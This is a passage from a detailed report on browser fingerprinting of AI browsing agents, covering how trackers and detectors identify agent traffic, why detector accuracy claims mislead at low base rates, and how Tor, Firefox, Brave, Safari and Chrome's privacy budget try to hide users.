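A local agent usually reports the attributes of the computer it runs on, so a tracker can follow it with the methods used to follow people. If a person browses by hand in the morning and lets an extension browse in the afternoon, the tracker can link the two sessions without detecting the agent.

Skyvern is a partial exception because it replaces some of the computer's values with its own. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it reported the same screen size and a New York time zone on both the Mac and the Linux machine, although the Mac was set to Los Angeles time. This hides some differences between users but also makes Skyvern easier to recognise.

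If a tracker notices the agent, the user can become easier to follow. Suppose 1,000 people share a browser fingerprint and 10 of them use an agent. If the tracker never applies the label "agent in use" by mistake, the label reduces the candidates from 1,000 to 10, which is −log₂ (1/100) ≈ 6.6 bits of information. If only 100 people shared the fingerprint and the same proportion used an agent, the label would leave one candidate.

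| Share of the anonymity set using an agent | Information in the label | Candidates left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 bit | 500 |

The average understates this risk. When 1 person in 100 uses an agent, the label has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because it barely narrows down the other 99. Nearly all the loss of privacy falls on the agent's user. Recognising the product can reduce that user's privacy further. If one in five agent users has Claude for Chrome, its name adds another 2.3 bits and leaves two candidates in every 1,000 people.

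How much an agent label helps a tracker link visits depends on the share of agent users among people with the same browser fingerprint. Agents may be rarer among people with old laptops than among those with new ones, so an agent user with an old laptop would stand out more. The label helps most when the agent is active on both visits. If the user browses by hand on one of them, a tracker that treats the label as a fixed attribute could wrongly conclude that the visits came from different people.

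### Recognising the same model on another website

If attributes are not enough, a tracker might try to match an agent's behaviour across sites. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained to recognise 14 models on one task or website could recognise them on another.

| Training data | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The same task set | 0.73–0.79 |
| The other task set on the same website | 0.41–0.56 |
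| Both task sets on the same website | 0.71–0.81 |
| Both task sets on the other website | 0.26–0.30 |

On an unfamiliar website, the classifier still did about four times better than guessing, but it was wrong far more often than right. Training on both of a site's task sets brought the scores back to about their original level. A site operator can therefore make up for differences between tasks by recording a range of tasks.

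The averages hide large differences between models. The classifier identified UI-TARS-1.5-7B with an F1 of 0.71 to 0.83 even after training on the site's other task set. For Qwen3.5-27B, it scored above 0.90 on both Wikipedia sets after training on the same set, but 0.02 or less after training on the other one. A drop this large suggests that something besides the questions, such as server speed, may have changed between the two sets of runs.

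The test across websites puts the observer in a weak position, because the classifier had no examples from the site where it had to identify the models. A tracker with a script on both sites could record known models on each and train on all the recordings. It could also compare the times and IP addresses of visits. Neef (2021), in *Uncovering Fingerprinting Networks*, scanned the 10,000 most popular websites and found several hundred networks of fingerprinting scripts that behaved alike. The companies behind them included Google, Yandex and FingerprintJS. Many trackers could therefore collect the same data on more than one site. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not train a classifier on both websites, so it is unclear how much that would help.

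Even a classifier that always identified the model correctly would not link a user's visits. If the 14 models were equally common, knowing the model would provide log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits of identifying information, and less on average if a few models dominated. Two visits by GPT-5.4 could come from one user or two. Visits by different models could also come from the same user, because many products let people switch models.

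An agent's behaviour might still reflect its user. Kang and colleagues note that human prompts affect how agents interact with pages, so a user who always gives the same unusual instructions might produce a recognisable pattern. Their experiment couldn't test this because they gave every agent the same basic instructions.

### Cookies, accounts and the task itself

Cookies can link visits far more reliably than any of these methods. Fayolle and colleagues used one on their test sites to connect each agent's first page request with the form it submitted later. A tracker can link visits to different sites if the browser accepts and returns its third-party cookie on both. Trackers can also exchange the identifiers they have each assigned to the same browser, which is called cookie syncing.

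Local agents can share their user's cookies, and ChatGPT Agent keeps its own between sessions. If OpenAI stores those cookies separately for each customer, as it would need to do to keep their accounts apart, a site could use them to recognise one customer among millions with the same fingerprint.

Accounts create even more durable links because they survive a change of browser, computer or agent. If an agent gives two shops the same email address, phone number or delivery address, the shops can link the visits by comparing their records, whether the agent runs locally or in the cloud.

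The agent's task can also link its visits when it doesn't sign in. Web addresses often contain search terms, usernames or email addresses, so Crichton and colleagues kept only the domain in their data, but a real tracker doesn't need to discard the rest.

Suppose a shopper asks a cloud agent to find a discontinued kettle in a particular colour, and the agent searches three shops within two minutes. If the shops include the search phrase in the page address, a tracker on all three can record the same phrase each time. A phrase that appears in one search out of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, more than ten times the estimated entropy of ChatGPT Agent's fingerprint, and the short time between visits narrows the possibilities further. This link normally lasts only as long as the task. But if the agent signs in at one shop, and that shop shares the customer's email address with the tracker, the tracker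 can connect all three visits to a person.

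## Judging a detector's claims on real traffic

People were rare in the data used to test agent detectors, making up 7% of the sessions in the *FP-Agent* study and 10% of the visits that Kang and colleagues classified. On most real sites, people far outnumber agents, so a score of 99% or 100% in these tests means something different there.

### What 99% means when agents are rare

Suppose a detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. A site operator needs to know how often a flagged visitor really is an agent, which is the detector's precision. This depends on the base rate, the share of visits that agents make. With a base rate π, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

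precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 100,000 visits by people and agents.

| Agents' share of visits | Agents flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 2% | 1,980 | 980 | 67% |
| 0.5% | 495 | 995 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |

Every row uses the same detector. For 95% of its flags to be correct when agents make 0.5% of visits, it could wrongly flag only about one person in 3,800.

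Accuracy, the share of all visits labelled correctly, is misleading when agents are rare. If agents make 0.5% of visits, a program that labels every visit human is 99.5% accurate but catches no agents. The F1 score also depends on the mix of visitors, because it includes precision. A site operator should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

### How many visits agents make

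The most quoted traffic figures count all bots. IBM's *The web's top user?* cites Cloudflare's figure that bots made 57.6% of web requests in June 2026, and quotes an IBM specialist who attributes much of this to scrapers and search indexing. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear call the non-human majority "agent traffic" in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on Cloudflare's blog. Their term combines browsing agents with crawlers, which download pages in bulk for search indexes or model training. Many crawlers name themselves in their headers and don't run a full browser, so a site can exclude them before it looks for agents.

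AI bots make up a much smaller share of traffic. Cloudflare (2025) attributed 4.2% of requests for web pages to AI bots other than Google's crawler, which made another 4.5%. TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Both counts include crawlers, and *terms.txt* (2026) warns that published bot shares are not directly comparable and do not isolate agents.

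Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure of 38.7% once as the share of the top million websites that received AI bot traffic, and once as the share of all web traffic that came from AI bots. Only the first is plausible given Cloudflare's other figures.

HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, separates agents from crawlers. According to its report *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, training crawlers 74%, and scrapers that fetch fresh information for AI products 24%. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), a company representative put agents at about 2% of the online traffic it observed. This is probably the same figure, mistakenly given as a share of all observed traffic instead of AI-driven traffic, which would greatly overstate agents' share.

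If agents made 1.7% of the requests in Cloudflare's 4.2%, they accounted for about 0.07% of all page requests, or one in 1,400. This is a rough estimate because the two companies have different customers and one visit can involve many requests. Agents' share would be higher if crawlers were excluded, and agent traffic has grown since. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports a 27% rise in August 2026 alone. Even ten times the estimate would be 0.7%, so a base rate of 2% may be too high for an ordinary site.

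Base rates also differ between sites and between pages. In August, online shops received 46% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security observed. Product and search pages accounted for 80% of agents' activity, and checkout pages for 2.1%. A shop should therefore estimate precision separately for its search and checkout pages.

An operator can't simply use the share of flagged visits as the base rate. When agents make 0.5% of visits, the detector in the example flags 1.49%, about three times too many. If q is the flagged share, the corrected estimate is

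π = (q − f) / (d − f).

The correction works only if the operator knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If that rate could be as high as 1.5%, the detector could flag 1.49% of traffic even with no agents present.

### What a perfect score on a small sample allows

Kang and colleagues' combined classifier made no errors on its 30 human visitors. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n independent people is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

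f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector is tested on 30 people and wrongly flags none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper 95% confidence bound). At that rate, if agents made 2% of visits and the detector caught all of them, only 18% of the visits it flagged would be from agents.

The *FP-Agent* study has 546 student sessions, of which about 109 would be in the test data. The classifier made no errors when it used browser and behavioural features together, which gives an upper bound of 2.7% on its error rate for student sessions if the sessions are independent. But they came from only 56 students, and one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. If the classifier always gave the same result for the same student, the effective sample size would be at most 56.

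| Independent people, no false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 56 | 5.2% |
| 109 | 2.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

In Kang and colleagues' study, all 30 people used the same laptop, so the row for one person applies to machine-dependent attributes such as the TLS code.

These bounds account only for chance, and they are valid only if the people tested are a random sample of the site's visitors. Even a larger sample of students would be weak evidence of how the detector performs on a site used mainly by pensioners.

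### What the classifier has seen before

A test measures performance on new visitors only if the researchers keep those visitors out of the training data. Wang and colleagues do not report putting all of each student's sessions in either the training data or the test data. If they split the sessions at random, almost every student in the test data was also in the training data, since each contributed nearly ten sessions. The classifier could then have learned to recognise particular students' laptops and typing.

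Kang and colleagues split their data better in this respect, because each human run came from a different person. To check whether the classifier was recognising the laptop or network, they removed the features most likely to reveal either, and the combined score did not fall. They also left out one timing measure because they had calculated it from all of an agent's runs, including the test run.

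Even so, their human visitors behaved more uniformly than real ones would. The researchers told them to visit each page once and close the tab at the end, whereas shoppers often go back and forth between products. The *FP-Agent* students used a separate version of the site with some data-collection scripts turned off for privacy. If this left the same values blank for every student, the classifier could have used the blanks to recognise them as human.

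Both studies are also closed-world tests, in which every visitor belongs to a category the classifier was trained on. Real sites are visited by new agents and new versions of old ones. OpenAI closed Atlas, one of the seven agents in the *FP-Agent* study, on 9 August 2026, about three months after the study appeared. In the same month, OpenAI's software-engineering agent Codex, which has its own browser, first appeared in HUMAN Security's figures, with 7.3% of agent traffic. ChatGPT Agent's share rose from 6% to 19.8% in a month.

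Codex, the agent Genspark and the browser-hosting service Browserbase together made up 10.9% of August's agent traffic, and none of them was in FP-Agent's training data. The real share of agents outside the training data may well be higher, since HUMAN can count only the agents it recognises. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their classifier on later dates or new versions.

The way researchers divide the data determines what a score means:

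| Kept out of training | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Some sessions | Recognition of familiar visitors |
| Some people | Performance on new people |
| Some machines | Performance on new hardware and settings |
| All data after a certain date | Performance after software updates |
| One agent product | Treatment of an unknown agent |
| One task or website | Performance on unfamiliar pages |

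A detector can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, as FP-Agent did when it used only behavioural data on a new task.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

There is little direct evidence on how often detectors flag people by mistake. The largest recent study of blocking, *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026), used only automated browsers: Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. The browsers loaded the home pages of the 10,000 most popular websites from a data centre in Germany.

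Headless Chromium received an error that suggested blocking on 15.2% of sites, compared with 6.8% to 7.2% for the other three set-ups. The researchers attributed 82% of the blocking to bot detection, because the error page carried a detection company's signature or because the site treated the four set-ups differently. The rest of the blocking may have had other causes, such as the visitor's location.

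The study included only automated visits, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates, which would require human visits. The percentages do show that many sites decide on simple evidence. Among the sites that refused only headless Chromium, the headers alone explained about 75% of the refusals.

Blocking also depended far more on the company delivering the site than on the site's popularity. At least one browser was blocked on 37% of the sites delivered by Cloudflare and 26% of those delivered by Akamai, compared with 5% for Google. If one large provider misjudges a person, they could therefore lose access to many unrelated sites.

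The harm from this blocking is best documented for research crawlers. Detectors correctly label them as automated, but blocking them distorts what researchers know about the web. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 papers based on automated crawls and found that 83% did not discuss blocking and only 5% reported how often it happened. They cite a 2025 study in which automated crawls missed up to 45% of the fingerprinting sites that real users encountered. Crawl-based studies may therefore underestimate how common fingerprinting is.

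The agent studies do not report separate results for people who use privacy tools, assistive technology, unusual devices or shared networks, though there are good reasons to expect more false alarms in these groups. Someone using a screen reader or only a keyboard may leave no pointer trail. Dictation software and password managers can insert a whole line of text without a key press. VPN traffic often comes from data centres, as cloud agents' traffic does, and a person on an office network shares an address with anyone there who runs a bot. A privacy browser may report inconsistent values, and an unusual device may report values absent from the training data.

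A low average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose 2% of a site's visitors use a screen reader, and a detector flags half of them but nobody else. Its overall false-alarm rate is 1%. A test with 100 randomly chosen people would include about two screen-reader users, so it could easily miss the problem.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated visits. If each visit carried an independent 1% risk, a person who visited 20 times would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, a detector is likely to wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, because their software and habits stay the same.

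Wrong labels are becoming more serious as more sites block agents. HUMAN's customers blocked 8.2% of agent traffic in April 2026 and 21.9% in August, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing* (2026). These figures cover traffic that HUMAN had classified as agent traffic, so they cannot show how much of it came from people.

### Designing a better test

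A test should match the decision the site wants to make. If the site plans to block agents before they see a product page, the test should use only the evidence available at that point. The developers should fix the detector and its threshold before collecting the test data. If they choose the threshold that gives the best result on the test visitors, the score will overstate how well the detector works on new visitors.

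The human sample should consist of people using their own devices and networks, on pages where they can behave normally. To support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the detector must be tested on at least 299 independent people without a false alarm. If there is one false alarm, the required number rises to 473. A claim about screen-reader users needs a sample of that size from screen-reader users alone, so developers will have to recruit such groups deliberately.

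The agent sample should include products, harnesses and versions that were not in the training data, and the detector should be able to return "unknown". The test should also include ordinary crawlers and automation tools, because otherwise a detector that only recognises automation might appear to recognise agents.

The operator should next run the detector on the live site without letting it block anyone. Most live visits have no reliable label, so the operator should create labelled visits by inviting people to use the site and sending agents from known accounts. Agents that sign their requests provide more labels, but they are the easiest to recognise, so a test that relied on them would overstate the detection rate. The operator should repeat the test regularly and after major product updates.

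The results should include how many people and agents were tested and how many errors the detector made in each group, so that a site can apply its own base rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar agents and makes no false alarms among 2,995 independent people who are representative of the site's visitors. Its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If agents make 0.5% of visits, at least about 82% of its flags are right, compared with 33% for a detector that catches 99% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of people.

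## How noise, rounding and uniform browsers hide a visitor

Detectors and trackers both rely on the values a browser reports, and the browser can change what it reports to protect its user. It can withhold a value (blocking), report the same value for every user (normalisation), round the value (quantisation) or add noise to it (randomisation).

Suppose a script measures the width of a hidden word and always gets a whole number of pixels from 100 to 163. The site has 6,400 visitors, 100 for each of the 64 possible widths. The reading therefore carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits and leaves each visitor in an anonymity set of 100. The table shows three readings that each of two sites might get from a visitor whose true width is 130.

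| Design | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 130, 130, 130 | 130, 130, 130 |
| Blocking | Error each time | Error each time |
| Normalisation | 120, 120, 120 | 120, 120, 120 |
| Quantisation | 124, 124, 124 | 124, 124, 124 |
| Fresh noise | 133, 126, 131 | 128, 137, 130 |
| Noise from a secret seed | 133, 133, 133 | 127, 127, 127 |

### Blocking

A browser can block an interface, so that any script requesting the width gets an error or an empty answer. The response would carry no information if every visitor's browser did this, but if only one in 100 does, it narrows the visitor down to 64 people out of 6,400. That reveals 6.6 bits, more than the 6 bits the block was meant to hide. Laperdrix and colleagues recount that Eckersley described this as a paradox of privacy tools, because a rare defence can make its user easier to recognise.

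A browser can also compare each script's address with a list of known trackers and refuse to load any that match. A blocked third party learns nothing from that page, not even the visitor's IP address, but the site's own code and any unlisted tracker still get the true width. According to Vekaria and colleagues, Firefox and Edge block fingerprinting scripts using a list from the company Disconnect, while Brave also checks what a script does when it runs. Lists are always incomplete, and one large crawl found that popular privacy tools missed many fingerprinting scripts, especially lesser-known ones.

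The extension NoScript blocks all JavaScript unless the user allows it. While scripts are blocked, a site cannot measure the word, but it still receives the connection and headers. Pages that depend on scripts also stop working.

### Normalisation and quantisation

A browser that uses normalisation reports 120 whatever the true width is, so a site can't use the reading to tell that browser's users apart. If one visitor in 100 uses this browser and the site can recognise it, each of them is in a group of 64. Blocking gives the same group size, but the page gets an error instead of a usable number. Cloud agents have a similar effect as a side effect of how they run, since ChatGPT Agent has so few fingerprints that a site can recognise the product but not the individual customer.

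This protection depends on which attributes the browser normalises. If it normalises the width but not another 6-bit attribute, that attribute still has 64 possible values, as many as there are users in the group, and many of those users could be unique again. Some attributes are hard to normalise because the hardware produces them. The research system UniGL normalises 3D graphics by rewriting the drawing instructions so that different graphics cards produce the same picture.

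With quantisation, the browser divides the 64 widths into 8 steps and reports the lowest width in each, so anything from 124 to 131 becomes 124. The entropy falls from 6 bits to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and each anonymity set grows eightfold, from 100 to 800. Each doubling of the step size removes one bit. Repeating the measurement does not help the observer, because a width of 130 always gives 124.

The observer still learns which step the visitor is in, and this information adds up across attributes. Five independent attributes rounded to 3 bits each have 32,768 possible combinations. If these were equally common, about 82% of the 6,400 visitors would be unique. Rounding also exaggerates small differences at the edge of a step. Two visitors with widths of 131 and 132 pixels get different values, and a visitor whose width changes from one to the other after an update appears to move a whole step.

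Rescorla (2021), in *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget*, points out that even rounding screen widths to multiples of 1,024 pixels would still separate smartphones from large displays. Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Brave and Safari already use rounding to make their clocks less precise, because very fine timing can reveal what else a computer is doing.

### Fresh noise and averaging

The simplest form of randomisation adds new noise to every reading. If the true width is x, reading number i is

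yᵢ = x + eᵢ,

where the noise eᵢ averages zero and, in this example, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. A single reading is within about 7.8 pixels of the true width 95% of the time. It reveals roughly 2 of the 6 bits, less than a rounded value does.

A script can take more readings and average them. The errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average of n independent readings is 4/√n. To separate two widths one pixel apart, the observer needs a margin of error of no more than half a pixel. At 95% confidence, this requires

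1.96 × 4/√n ≤ 0.5, so n ≥ (1.96 × 4 / 0.5)² ≈ 246.

| Readings averaged | 95% margin of error, in pixels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 62 | 1.0 |
| 246 | 0.5 |

A script can easily measure a word 246 times during a visit, and after that many measurements the noise hides almost nothing. Doubling the noise would raise the number to 984, which is still feasible, and would make the measurements less useful to legitimate pages. Databases that use noise to protect people have the same problem, so they limit how many queries anyone can make. Snyder and Livshits argue in *Brave, Fingerprinting, and Privacy Budgets* that browsers have few ways to impose such a limit, because they cannot easily stop a site from repeating a query.

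FPRandom (2017), an early research design, changed Firefox's source code to add randomness. It slightly altered the results of canvas drawings and audio processing, which scripts can measure in similar ways. It also shuffled the order in which the browser lists the properties of JavaScript objects, since that order can reveal which browser is running. Browsers were already free to vary these details, and doing so has little effect on the user because pages rarely depend on the exact shade of a pixel or the order of such a list.

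Designers can add noise when the browser makes a drawing or when a script reads it. Canvas Defender, a Firefox extension, changes the pixel colours only when a script reads them back, so the picture on the screen stays the same. A research browser called DCB altered the functions that draw text, using a random number chosen when the browser started. Its drawings therefore stayed the same throughout a session, so a script could not remove the noise by repeating a drawing and averaging the results.

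### Noise from a secret seed

Current browsers combine that idea with separate noise for each site. Brave's *Fingerprinting defenses 2.0* describes the steps. When the browser starts, it creates a random secret k that no site can read. For each site the user visits, it combines k with the site's domain s using HMAC, a function that mixes a secret key into a hash. The result is a seed, from which the browser calculates the noise e:

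yₛ = x + e(HMAC(k, s)).

The same seed always gives the same noise, so the first site in the example receives 133 every time, and averaging 246 readings does not remove the 3-pixel error. A site cannot calculate the seed for another site without knowing k. When the browser restarts, it creates a new k and all the values change.

This stops a tracker from linking visits to different sites by matching exact values. Brave gives all third-party code on a page the seed of the site in the address bar, as its *Fingerprinting Protections* explains. A tracker embedded on both sites therefore receives 133 on one and 127 on the other. If the tracker had its own seed everywhere, it would receive the same value on both sites and could link the visits.

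Many trackers hash all their readings together, so one noisy value changes the whole hash. Trackers can respond by leaving that value out. Brave's *Fingerprint randomization* notes that a demonstration page for a well-known fingerprinting script began to ignore canvas and audio readings after Brave randomised them. Brave counts this as a success because the script then collects less information, but the remaining attributes may still be enough to link visits.

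The noisy width also reveals something about the true one. A reading of 133 means the true width is probably between 125 and 141. Two readings of the same browser on different sites typically differ by a few pixels, so readings of 105 and 155 almost certainly come from different browsers. An observer who could link 246 sessions to one person by other means, such as a login, could average out the noise and use the true width to recognise that person elsewhere.

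Within one site and session, the visitor remains as recognisable as before, and noise in a canvas drawing can make them easier to recognise. Thousands of people may share the same true drawing, but the noise can change many pixels, so each person's altered drawing may be unique on that site. This usually does little harm to privacy, since the site can recognise the visitor with its own cookie anyway. It matters when someone deletes the cookie but leaves the browser running, perhaps for weeks. When Mozilla planned seeded noise for Firefox, its developers considered changing the seed every day to protect such long sessions.

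### Tor Browser

Tor Browser relies on normalisation and quantisation. It also sends traffic through a series of relays to hide the user's IP address, so sites cannot use the address to tell apart users who otherwise look alike. Laperdrix and colleagues report that its design document listed 24 changes to the browser, such as removing plugins, supplying a standard set of fonts and blocking access to canvas and WebGL, the browser's 3D graphics interface.

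The Tor Project's *Understanding browser fingerprinting* says that making all users identical is practically impossible, so Tor Browser tries to reduce the number of groups into which each attribute divides them. It cannot fully hide the operating system or the language, because pages need them to work properly, but it restricts the languages it can request to a small set.

Tor Browser rounds the page area of a new window to a multiple of 200 pixels in width and 100 in height, according to the Tor Project's manual. For windows up to 2,000 by 1,000 pixels, this allows 10 widths and 10 heights, or 100 sizes instead of two million. If the user resizes the window, the browser adds blank margins around the page so that the page area still has one of a limited number of sizes. Mozilla developed this technique, called letterboxing, and announced it in 2019. Before then, someone who maximised the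 window on an unusual screen could become the only Tor Browser user with that window size.

A site can still recognise Tor Browser by its distinctive fingerprint and by the public addresses of the Tor network's exit relays. Laperdrix and colleagues cite a study in which 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular sites blocked Tor users or gave them a reduced service. The defence therefore hides which user is visiting much better than it hides which browser they use, and a site that distrusts Tor users can block them all.

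### Firefox

Firefox blocks known fingerprinting scripts, reports standard values for some hardware and adds noise to some pictures. Huang (2023), in *Intent to Prototype*, announced canvas noise for private windows in the test version of Firefox. The noise stayed the same throughout a session so that trackers could not cancel it out.

Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* describes changes completed in Firefox 145. The browser now hides details such as the number of processor cores, how many fingers a touchscreen can detect at once, and the size of the dock or taskbar. It also gives sites access only to the operating system's standard fonts and those needed for particular languages. Mozilla first introduced these changes in private windows and in the strict setting of its tracking protection.

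According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025), Firefox cut the share of users with a unique fingerprint from about 35% to 20% by reporting standard values for processor cores, screen size and touch input. A chart reproduced in TechRadar's *Firefox's new anti-fingerprinting protections cut user tracking by 70%* puts the share at over 60% with no protection. The 70% in that headline is therefore the reduction from all of Firefox's fingerprinting protections together, while these latest changes reduced the share by about 43%.

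Neither figure measures how many people trackers can follow. Mozilla says in its announcement that the number of trackable users fell by half, but a browser that shares its fingerprint with one other is no longer unique, yet trackers can still follow it easily with a little extra information, such as an IP address. The figures are good evidence that the changes removed a lot of identifying detail, but weaker evidence of how much tracking they prevented.

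Firefox 151 extended some of these protections to all users by default in 2026. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) says that the available screen area, the number of touch points and canvas readings now give uniform results. Mozilla expects this to reduce the share of unique users on Macs by more than 20%. If that is a relative reduction, a share of 35% would fall below 28%. The newsletter gives no forecast for other systems.

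### Brave and Safari

Brave introduced seeded noise in 2020 and calls it "farbling". The original design had off, default and maximum levels. The default level makes small changes to the true values, and is meant to stop companies that track people across much of the web and cannot spend much effort on any one person. Brave acknowledges that a determined attacker could get around it, and recommends Tor Browser to people who face targeted attacks. The maximum level returns random values that do not depend on the true ones. In the example, the browser would report a random width from 100 to 163. Averaging would not recover the true width of 130, but a page that needed it would not work properly.

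Brave also uses normalisation. Graphics interfaces can reveal the exact model of a computer's graphics card, and in a small crawl Brave found that most sites that used these interfaces did so only for fingerprinting. Sahib explains in *Brave improves protections against GPU fingerprinting* that Brave 1.93 gives every user the same generic graphics card name. It also empties the hardware description in WebGPU, a newer graphics interface, and adds noise to the browser's list of supported graphics features. The noise differs between sites and sessions. These protections are on by default on computers and Android phones.

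Apple added fingerprinting protection to private windows in Safari 17. Swipe Insight's *Apple Releases Safari Private Browsing 2.0, Opposes Google's Topics API* reports that it adds noise to canvas, WebGL and audio readings and returns fixed values for screen and window measurements. As in Brave, the noise changes with the site and the session. According to 9to5Mac, Apple turned the protection on for all browsing in iOS 26.

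Safari's new default, Advanced Fingerprinting Protection, limits what certain scripts can read but doesn't block requests to known tracking domains. Some marketers thought it did both, but PPC Land's *Safari 26 tracking changes to impact marketing measurement* explains that this is a separate setting with a similar name, Advanced Tracking and Fingerprinting Protection. Outside private windows, users have to turn that setting on themselves.

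A local agent that runs in one of these browsers would normally report the same altered values as its user. The protections do not change how the agent types, scrolls or clicks. Hiding the IP address requires a separate service, such as Apple's iCloud Private Relay or Brave's private windows with Tor.

### Chrome's privacy budget

Google proposed a different approach for Chrome, which would have limited the total information a site could read. Google's *Privacy Budget* describes the plan. Chrome would estimate how much information each attribute reveals, keep a running total for each site and set a maximum, B. A site could read true values only while the total stayed within the budget:

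Σ I(Rⱼ) ≤ B,

where I(Rⱼ) is the information in each of the site's readings, including the one it is requesting. If a request would exceed the budget, the browser would return an error, a noisy value or a generic one, or stop the page from storing or sending data.

With a budget of 10 bits, a site could read the 6-bit width and a 3-bit time zone. Another reading worth 5 bits would bring the total to 14, so the browser would return a degraded answer. The idea is attractive because the browser would not have to decide which scripts are trackers or which combinations of attributes are dangerous. In *Chrome's Proposed Privacy Budget?*, a message to Tor Browser's developers, Menda (2020) praised the idea and suggested that Google's preparatory measurements could help improve Tor Browser too.

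Critics doubted that anyone could decide how much identifying information to count for each attribute. A screen's width and height largely repeat each other, so counting both in full would count the same information twice. Rescorla argued that an accurate count would need a table of how often every combination of values occurs. The table would be too large to send to every browser, and it would contain sensitive data that Google could collect only by fingerprinting its users. Counting a fixed amount for each attribute would be simpler, but it would undercount rare values, which identify people most.

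The size of the budget raised a similar problem. If fingerprints were evenly spread among 2³² internet users (about 4.3 billion), a budget of 20 bits would leave groups of 4,096 people, and 24 bits would leave groups of 256. Real fingerprints are uneven, so some people would be in far smaller groups.

It was also unclear who should share a budget. Snyder and Livshits pointed out that if each domain had its own budget, a tracker could register ten domains, collect a tenth of the fingerprint through each and combine the results. If everything on a page shared one budget instead, an advertisement could use it up and leave the page itself without the values it needed.

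It was also hard to choose how long the budget should last. If it reset every hour or day, a tracker could collect the rest of the fingerprint later. If it lasted longer, a site that used one feature on Monday and another on Tuesday could fail for people who visited on both days. Pages would also fail unpredictably, because scripts can run in a different order each time a page loads. Ordinary sites already read a lot of browser information. In the Chrome usage statistics that Rescorla cites, scripts read the User-Agent string on 92% of page loads and the screen width on 65%.

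One objection to the budget is that it could itself become a fingerprint. Suppose 40 attributes each reveal one bit and the budget is 20 bits. A tracker uses up the budget by reading 20 attributes chosen at random. If the browser allows repeat readings of those 20 at the next visit but refuses the others, the tracker can test all 40 and recover the pattern. There are about 138 billion possible patterns (37 bits), enough to give everyone on Earth a different one.

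This attack would link visits to different sites only if the tracker had a single budget across those sites. Rescorla understood that Google planned to tie the budget to the site in the address bar, which should keep each pattern within one site. The attack is therefore a strong objection mainly to versions of the proposal in which sites share a budget. The problems of broken sites and of deciding how much of the budget each request uses apply to both kinds.

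Google's defenders called the proposal an early idea that would develop through discussion, but no browser adopted it. Vekaria and colleagues report that Google discontinued it because of concerns about broken websites and new ways to track people. Developers have since been deleting its code (Chromium's *[identifiability] Remove IdentifiabilityStudyState*). In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Google also announced that it was retiring IP Protection, which the proposal depended on to reduce what sites learn from the connection.

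### Looking alike or always looking different

Brave's main argument against normalisation is that browsers differ in too many ways to make them all look identical. Unusual hardware or an uncommon language can still expose someone whose other attributes are standard. Uniformity also works only when enough visitors to a site share the same fingerprint. If one visitor in 100 uses a uniform browser, a site with 6,400 visitors has 64 such users, but a site with 200 visitors has only two. *Farbling-based wrappers to hinder browser fingerprinting*, from the makers of the JShelter privacy extension, adds that users have to follow inconvenient steps to keep their fingerprints uniform.

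The argument about small sites also applies partly to randomisation. If a site can detect Brave and only two of its 200 visitors use it, the site can narrow a returning Brave user down to those two, however often their fingerprint values change. Randomisation works better against a tracker that needs an exact match across thousands of sites, which is what Brave designed it for.

Normalisation replaces the true value with a fixed one that contains no trace of it. An observer who collects readings across many sites and sessions learns nothing about the true width, whereas averaging readings with small amounts of noise can help reveal it. A uniform value also protects people within a single site. Tor Browser's developers accepted that randomisation could work but chose uniformity, which suits users who may face a patient and well-funded observer. Both designs can fail when a browser's values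 contradict each other.

Vekaria and colleagues conclude that browsers have generally settled on randomisation because it is easier to deploy. Practice seems more mixed in the latest releases. Firefox makes canvas readings uniform, and Brave does the same for graphics card names. The choice seems to depend on the attribute. Most sites do not need the name of a graphics card, and adding a little noise to a name makes little sense, so a generic name works well. Noise can work for images because nobody will notice small changes. Some values have to stay accurate. For example, Firefox still reports the real time zone because calendars and video-meeting sites need it.

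## Testing a defence against an observer who adapts

A realistic test of a defence needs an adaptive observer, meaning a site or tracker that knows the defence is in use and changes its method. For example, when a browser adds noise to its canvas readings, a tracker may start to ignore the canvas, look for signs of the noise or train on browsers that add it. Vekaria and colleagues note that trackers have kept adapting as browsers improved their protections.

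### Three scores for one defence

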